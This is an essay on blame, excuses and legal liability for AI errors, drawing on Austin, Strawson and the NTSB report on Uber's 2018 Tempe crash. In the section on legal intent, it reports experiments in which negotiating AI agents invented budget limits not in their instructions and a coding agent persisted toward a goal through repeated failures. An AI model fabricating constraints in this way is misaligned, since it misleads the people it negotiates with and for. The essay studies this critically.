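In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation. Someone who justifies an act admits doing it but denies that it was wrong, as an ambulance driver might after running a red light to save a life. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility. In one of Austin's examples, a man sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbour's. He shot it by mistake if he took it for his own, and by accident if he aimed at the right donkey but the animals moved as he fired.

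P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) describes a third kind of answer. When someone injures us, "He didn't know" is a reason not to resent him for that injury, though we might still resent him for others. "He's only a child" is a reason to exempt him, as philosophers now put it, from the usual demands altogether. Strawson thought we take an "objective" attitude to people we exempt, and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

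Correctly applying its own category does not justify the system's answer, because the patient needed a diagnosis that was correct by her doctors' categories. The answer would be justified only if the system's category were a better guide than the target standard, as when annotators of ImageNet photographs replaced their own label with GPT-4o's, and then it would not be an error.

The claim works better as an excuse. A system that misidentifies a disease on good evidence is like the man who shot the wrong donkey by mistake, while one that gives a wrong answer because of a flipped bit is more like the man who did it by accident. But an excuse is useful only to someone we could otherwise blame, and nobody resents GoogLeNet for calling a panda a gibbon. The network is exempt from blame, and would be just as exempt if its answer had been noise. Taking the intentional stance towards it does not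 change this, since we can predict a chess computer's moves from its goals without blaming it for them.

A machine that could understand a complaint and change its behaviour in response would be a harder case. But a system that applies a category consistently may still lack this ability.

### Excuses for the people involved

A mistake excuses only the one who made it. If a guard dog bites a postman because it takes him for a burglar, its mistake does not excuse an owner who left the gate open knowing that the dog attacked people in uniform. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the law holds keepers responsible for an animal's known dangerous habits without attributing intent to the animal. They think the case for holding people responsible is clearer with AI, because people design an AI system's objectives, unlike a dog's.

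The developer, the hospital and the doctor therefore each need their own excuse. The explanation of the system's error is evidence of what each of them could have known or done. Suppose the pattern came from one model of scanner, which the hospital that supplied the training data used mainly for patients with suspected meningitis. The developer could have discovered this by testing the system on scans from elsewhere, so the explanation counts against the developer. The hospital using the system decided which patients it would assess and whether a radiologist would check its answers, so the hospital has a poor excuse if it chose to go without a check.

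The doctor may have the best excuse. She had little reason to doubt the answer if the system had a good record, nobody had warned her about the pattern, and she could not see it in the scan. Her excuse is weaker if the patient's symptoms plainly did not fit meningitis.

The strength of an excuse also depends on the stakes. Austin noted that someone can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail, but not on a baby. Similarly, a pattern people can't see might excuse a company whose photo album mislabels a panda, but not a hospital that took no more care than the company did.

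### Errors that nobody could foresee

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the usual grounds for blaming the people involved do not apply to strange errors. On most philosophical accounts, people are to blame for a harm only if they knew that their action would probably cause it and that this mattered morally. Engineers cannot know this about a strange error because they cannot predict when it will happen or what the wrong answer will be.

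Ignorance does not always excuse an error. A driver who never has his brakes checked cannot defend himself by saying he did not know they were worn. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow the term "benighting omission" for a failure to do something that would have ended one's ignorance. They argue that nobody is guilty of one when a system makes a strange error. Nobody has yet developed the theory of artefacts that Buckner wants, and without it the engineers could not have learned what to expect from any investigation.

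They qualify this argument. Many errors are not strange, and developers who fail to look for ordinary ones, or ignore them when deciding how to use a system, bear some of the blame. People who know that strange errors happen must also allow for them when assessing risks, even if they cannot predict the specific errors. Patients may need to hear about strange errors before they consent to AI in their care. If the people responsible hide this risk, they are culpable for harm that patients could not have foreseen.

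Rathkopf and Heinrichs also describe a difficulty unrelated to strangeness. One company often trains a network for general use and a separate group then adapts it for medicine, so it is hard to blame anyone in particular. They still reject the view that machine learning ends culpability. They say in their introduction that there can be harm for which no one can be blamed, but later call it unlikely that nobody will have any culpability. Both can be true if such cases are possible but rare.

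The qualifications weaken the argument more than Rathkopf and Heinrichs acknowledge, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open can foresee an attack without knowing who the victim will be. Similarly, a hospital that lets a network choose among hundreds of diagnoses knows that some of the network's answers will be badly wrong. The hospital may have no way of learning which ones, but it could ask a doctor to confirm each diagnosis before treatment begins.

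The argument therefore fully excuses only people who took reasonable precautions against every kind of wrong answer. Some hospitals will meet that standard. If a hospital tested its system thoroughly and a competent radiologist reviewed the scan, but the system and the radiologist both missed the tumour, there may be nobody to blame.

### After the first explanation

If the researchers publish their explanation of the meningitis error in March and the system makes the same error with another patient in April, it seems nobody can still claim to be surprised.

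This is right about some people but not others. If the pattern is a faint grid that doctors can see once they know to look for it, a doctor who has read the warning and does not look has lost her excuse. A doctor keeps her excuse if nobody told her about the pattern, or if nobody can see it, because then she is no better able to catch the error in April than she was in March.

The hospital is in a different position, because it now knows that the system makes this error and has chosen to keep using it. It can no longer plead ignorance. But if the system misdiagnoses far fewer patients than doctors working alone, and no affordable check would catch the remaining errors, the hospital may be justified in continuing to use it despite knowing that some patients will suffer.

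People can also disagree about whether the second error is the same kind as the first. Suppose NarxCare, after its error over the pets' prescriptions, flags a father whose child's prescriptions are under his name. Its maker could say this error is new because it involves a child rather than a pet. A critic could reply that both errors come from assuming that people take every drug listed under their name.

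If the company may describe each error as narrowly as it likes, every error will be the first of its kind, and the company will always have an excuse. The critic's description is fairer because someone could have used it to predict the second error. A charitable explanation is credible only if it, too, can be used to predict later errors. So the better a developer can show that the first error was reasonable by the system's own lights, the harder it will usually be to claim surprise at the next one.

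This could give companies a motive not to investigate their systems' errors. Gervais and Nay describe two legal remedies. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it, and this may apply to a company that refuses to stress-test a risky system. They also suggest that courts may draw unfavourable conclusions about a company that controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour.

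### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving the car at about 45 miles an hour, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done.

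The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to help predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it treated "other" objects as standing still. It also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

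| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
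| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car could not avoid Herzberg without braking harder than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second in such emergencies, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software was also programmed not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

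The software never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), suggests that even this label might not have been enough. The software did not treat pedestrians away from a crossing as trying to cross. It could predict their crossing only from their measured movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

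Many of the software's individual predictions were reasonable by its own lights, but the sequence as a whole was not. A bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along it, so it was sensible to predict that path for something the software had just labelled a bicycle. But a person who cannot decide whether a distant shape is a car or a bicycle still remembers that it has been moving from left to right. The software lost its record of the object's past movement each time it changed the label, so it repeatedly treated a woman crossing the road as an object that had just appeared.

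This was not a strange error, because people could see the woman and the bicycle, and "bicycle" is not a radically wrong label for someone pushing one. The oddest parts of the explanation, that the system discarded objects' tracking history and assumed people crossed only at crossings, came from Uber's design. Rathkopf and Heinrichs's argument therefore does not excuse Uber.

The NTSB found that the danger was foreseeable and that Uber had not adequately managed an "anticipated safety risk". Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing the road away from crossings, and Uber had trained them for it. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". A developer can likewise foresee many kinds of strange errors without knowing exactly when or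 where they will occur.

The Board identifies causes and does not assign legal fault or blame. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and the Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

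Uber had also removed safeguards that did not depend on its software's labels. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

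Explaining the error by the software's own lights helped most in repairing it. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber told the NTSB that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and because the newer version included other changes, the result does not show how much these two repairs achieved.

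The explanation adds less to the finding about responsibility. The Board criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against failures that anyone should expect from experimental software. That criticism would stand even if the labels had changed because of random noise. If anything, the explanation makes Uber look slightly worse, because it traces the error to a design decision about what information to discard, rather than to some vague confusion in the car.

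The operator's experience also explained her behaviour. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB cites research showing that people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails. The Board still named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also held that Uber should have expected operators to become complacent and done more to prevent it. So an explanation that makes one party's mistake easier to understand can also show what another party should have planned for.

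### Whether the law needs the machine's intent

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, but other legal claims, such as fraud, depend on intent. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never simply described what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. A Virginia court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to take him seriously. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds.

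Gervais and Nay propose that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. They would consider how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky its setting is. Conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

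Gervais and Nay support the proposal with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build server software while the setup produced repeated failures, and in 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times, and some invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. They argue that such results make it harder for companies to claim that they did not know how agents behave. Deploying an agent without safeguards could then count as recklessness, meaning the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments and first evaluated the results with little human guidance, so other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the figures.

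In "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start instead from the premise that AI programs have no intentions but do create risks. They argue that the law can handle such cases with objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Gabriel Hallevy goes further than either pair and proposes holding AI systems themselves criminally liable. Gervais and Nay reply that nobody can punish, deter or shame a system, and that any cost would fall on its developer or deployer anyway.

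A charitable explanation could matter to a legal claim that depends on intent. Suppose a shop's AI agent tells a customer that a 9.11-metre cable is longer than a 9.8-metre one, and tests show that it compared the numbers as if they were Bible verses. If a court used Gervais and Nay's approach, those results would be evidence of an honest mistake, unlike an invented budget limit. They might protect the shop from a fraud claim, though the customer could probably still get her money back.

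Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court would ask whether a reasonable shop would have let the agent compare lengths without testing it. For most errors this is the better question, because the court can answer it without deciding what the agent believed. Attributing intent is more useful when a system does something that would be deliberate wrongdoing in a person, such as lying to get a better price.

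### Compensation without a culprit

Because culpability may be hard to establish, Rathkopf and Heinrichs propose compensating victims without first identifying a culprit, while still trying to hold careless people to account. Gervais and Nay suggest ways to provide this compensation, including compulsory insurance and shared funds.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog USA, 2019). Settling was easier because the crash involved one car and one large company. The patient with the tumour might face a developer, a firm that adapted the system and a hospital, each blaming the others. A fund could pay her while they argued.

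Money would not satisfy a victim who wants to see someone punished. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that some victims will want retribution when nobody deserves it, and think people may have to give up some retributive habits. Compensation without blame could also make developers less careful if everyone paid the same into the fund. Insurers could avoid this by charging more for systems that do more harm, whatever the cause of their errors, so developers would still gain by finding and fixing the cause.
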